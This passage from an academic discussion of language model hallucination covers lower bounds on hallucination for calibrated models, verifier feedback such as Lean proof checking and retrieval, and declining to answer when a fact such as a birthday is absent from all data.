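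Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the hallucinations that matter in practice come from the data or the algorithm, not from diagonalisation. This seems right, but it doesn't remove the minimum hallucination rate that Kalai and Vempala proved for calibrated models. Suzuki and colleagues set that result aside as a case where the training text differs from real text. However, it applies even when both follow the same distribution, as long as the training text leaves some facts out.

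A system can also keep producing new statements if something checks its output. Das and Srivastava suggest that innovation leads to hallucination only when there is no feedback on meaning, so feedback might remove a model's false statements without stopping it from producing new ones. For example, a model that writes proofs in Lean can propose new steps, and Lean rejects any that don't follow. This approach takes extra computation and works only where a reliable check exists. For facts, retrieved documents can partly serve as that check, because the system can look up a statement it hasn't seen before.

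If a person's birthday appears in no training text or document, a language model has no rule for working it out and no way to check a guess, so it can reliably avoid a false answer only by declining to answer.
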